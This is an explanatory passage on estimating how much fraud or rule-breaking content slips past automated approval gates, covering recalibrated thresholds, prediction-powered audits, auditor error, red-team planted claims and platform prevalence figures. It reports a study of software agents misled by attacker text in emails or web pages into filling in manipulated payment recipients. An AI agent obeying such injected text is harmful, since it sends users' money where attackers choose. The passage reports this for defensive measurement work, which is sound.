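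Recalibrating on examples of a new attack restores a guaranteed limit on the harm that gets through, but it can also interfere with most harmless activity. Rahman and colleagues tested software agents that fill in fields, such as the recipient of a payment, while an attacker tries to mislead them through text in an email or web page. They aimed to let through a manipulated value in at most 2% of the most sensitive fields. When the attackers' values no longer appeared word for word in the text, a simple threshold set on the old attacks let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. After recalibration with labelled examples of the new attack, the researchers' own method let through 0.04%, but it also blocked or changed 84% of the harmless fields.

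Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, allow for people who react to the threshold. Their lender starts by sending every application to review and then lowers the threshold in steps. A step is allowed only if

measured loss + sampling margin + τ × size of the step ≤ limit

Here τ is the most that people's reaction could add to the loss per unit of change in the threshold. Suppose the retailer's loss limit is 0.10% and it wants to lower its threshold by 0.01. If it measures a loss of 0.05% with a sampling margin of 0.03%, and expects people's reaction to add at most 0.02%, it can go ahead because the total does not exceed 0.10%.

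In simulations with credit data, the loss stayed within the limit even though applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that got them approved. However, the limit was 30% of all applicants in a dataset where half were bad risks, so the lender could have approved up to 60% of the bad ones. The lender also has to guess τ from experience, and the method sometimes ends with no automatic approvals. It also assumes that the same threshold always produces the same behaviour, but the retailer's 400 shaped claims arrived without any change in the threshold.

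Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker change inputs in any way. Their method collects a batch of new items before deciding on any of them. It then looks for alternative rules that agree with the model on past items but disagree with it on many of the new ones, and rejects the items where they disagree. This would reveal a suspicious cluster of near-identical claims even if each looked normal by itself. The method guarantees few errors on the new items and few rejections of items like the past ones. It can't limit total rejections, because in a heavy attack most of the batch may deserve rejection.

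The retailer could hold refunds for a day to form a batch, but an instant-payment system could not. The stronger results also hold only if some rule labels every item correctly. If the best available rule is wrong on 0.1% of items, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and wrongful rejections below the order of √0.001, or about 3%, which is far above the retailer's ordinary error rate.

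### Using a model to sharpen the estimate

Since promises about future claims are so fragile, the retailer may prefer to get more out of its audits. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, combines a few checked items with a model's predictions for all of them:

estimate = predicted total + correction from the audited items

Suppose a second model, which uses the courier's records, predicts 200 bad claims among the 80,400 approved. It predicts two among the 804 audited claims, but staff find five. The model's count is three too low in this 1% sample, so the correction adds 300 to its total, giving an estimate of 500 bad claims.

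The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, because the audit corrects the model's errors. A good model narrows the interval. If the second model flagged 60% of the bad claims and 0.1% of the sound ones, the estimate's typical error would fall by about a quarter, as if staff had done 75% more checks. The gate's own model would help much less, since it has already scored the shaped claims wrongly.

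The audited claims must be a random sample, or the retailer must know each claim's chance of being audited and weight the corrections accordingly. The labels must be correct, and the model must not have been trained on the audit results used to correct it. The usual intervals also assume a fairly large number of errors in the sample, so they are rough when there are only three to correct.

### Labels that come late, or only for some

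Without audits, the retailer depends on outcomes that may take months to appear. If 40% of stolen-card losses usually surface within a month, 48 reports after a month suggest a final total of 120. An attacker can make this estimate too low by choosing victims who check their statements less often. The method doesn't work at all for false refunds, because nobody reports them.

Lenders have a different gap in their data, because they learn who repays only among the people they approve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It doesn't bias a lender's measurement of losses on approved loans, provided the lender waits long enough. But the lender can't tell what would happen at a lower threshold, or what share of all bad applicants the gate stops. To find out, it would have to approve a small random sample of the applications it normally rejects, and accept the losses.

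If the retailer audits only in the first week of each month, it will miss an attack in the second week. Spreading the audits over every day removes this gap, but they can still miss short attacks. With a 1% audit rate, there is a 61% chance that staff check none of a burst of 50 shaped claims worth $15,000.

A manager who looks at the results every day also has more chances to see a misleading one. An ordinary 95% limit is valid for one look at a time chosen in advance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses randomly checked items to derive an upper limit on selective risk that remains valid however often someone looks. The limit applies to a chosen window of time, so a short attack can still be averaged out over a long one.

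### Harm that auditors miss, and harm they imagine

All the estimates so far assume perfect auditors. If auditors recognise a share s of the bad claims and wrongly call a share f of the sound ones bad, the retailer can correct the rate they report:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

If s is 70% and f is 1%, auditors in the bad week would on average call 1.41% of approved claims bad, although only 0.60% are. The formula recovers the true rate only if the retailer knows f very precisely.

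| Assumed rate of false accusations | Estimated share of bad claims |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.31% |
| 1.0% | 0.60% |
| 1.4% | 0.02% |

When bad claims are very rare, an error of half a percentage point can double the estimate or hide the attack entirely. Careful second reviews of the claims flagged as bad may then improve the estimate more than a larger audit would.

### Planted claims and red teams

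The retailer can also submit bad claims itself and count how many pass. A red team, a group paid to attack the system, can adapt its claims after each failure. If the team files 200 disguised claims and 80 pass, the pass rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 47%.

This doesn't show how much fraud gets through. Rahman and colleagues write the relationship as a product:

rate of successful attacks = share of items under attack × pass rate of attacks

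If fraudsters try 1,000 such claims a week, 400 get paid, and if they try 100, only 40 do. The retailer can't tell from planted claims which of these is happening. In the main tests by Rahman and colleagues, 85% to 94% of the most sensitive fields were under attack, so their overall rates would be much lower in a system that attackers rarely target.

The same product explains how a good average can hide a complete failure. In one of their tests, a method that limited the average over all fields kept the overall rate of successful attacks at 2.9%, well within a 10% limit, but let through every attack on the most sensitive fields. Setting a separate limit for each kind of field avoids this, but rare kinds have too little data. With n past examples, conformal risk control can't guarantee a rate below 1 / (n + 1), so 22 examples can't support a limit below about 4%.

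A pass rate also covers only the attacks that someone thought to plant. A low rate on last year's disguises may mean that the model has learned them while fraudsters have moved on. Planted claims work better for testing auditors, as long as the auditors don't know which claims are planted and the retailer removes those claims before counting real fraud.

### What platforms publish

Large platforms publish estimates of this kind for content that breaks their rules. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of video views that go to videos breaking its policies. The first published figure, released in April 2021, was 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of videos, so the estimate includes violations that its automatic systems missed, which a count of removed videos would leave out.

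Meta's prevalence figures also count views. Its reviewers label a sample of views, and for some violations Meta oversamples content that seems likely to break the rules, as in the retailer's split design. Meta put hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. For some very rare violations it publishes only an upper limit, much as the retailer would after a clean audit.

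Counting views gives more weight to content that many people see. That makes sense for a shocking video but less for fraud, because a scam that reaches 50 carefully chosen people can do more damage than one that a million people ignore. Even a rate of 0.17% means 1.7 million views of violating videos in every billion. Reviewers also judge content against the written policy, so a measure like this would have missed the 77% of the Singapore police's scam examples that didn't break Meta's rules.

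### Figures an operator should report

- The number and value of items approved unread, and coverage.
- The estimated number of bad items among them, their rate and the money or harm involved, each with a 95% interval. For the retailer's uniform audit, these are 500 claims (160 to 1,160), 0.62% (0.2% to 1.45%) and $150,000 ($49,000 to $349,000).
- The number of checks and finds at each audit rate, including groups with no finds and the upper limit for each.
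- How often auditors miss bad items and wrongly accuse good ones, and how the operator measured this.
- The pass rate of planted attacks, with the kinds of attack and the date of the test.
- The share of outcomes still unknown, and how long they usually take to arrive.
- For any guarantee, the changes in people's behaviour that would make it invalid.
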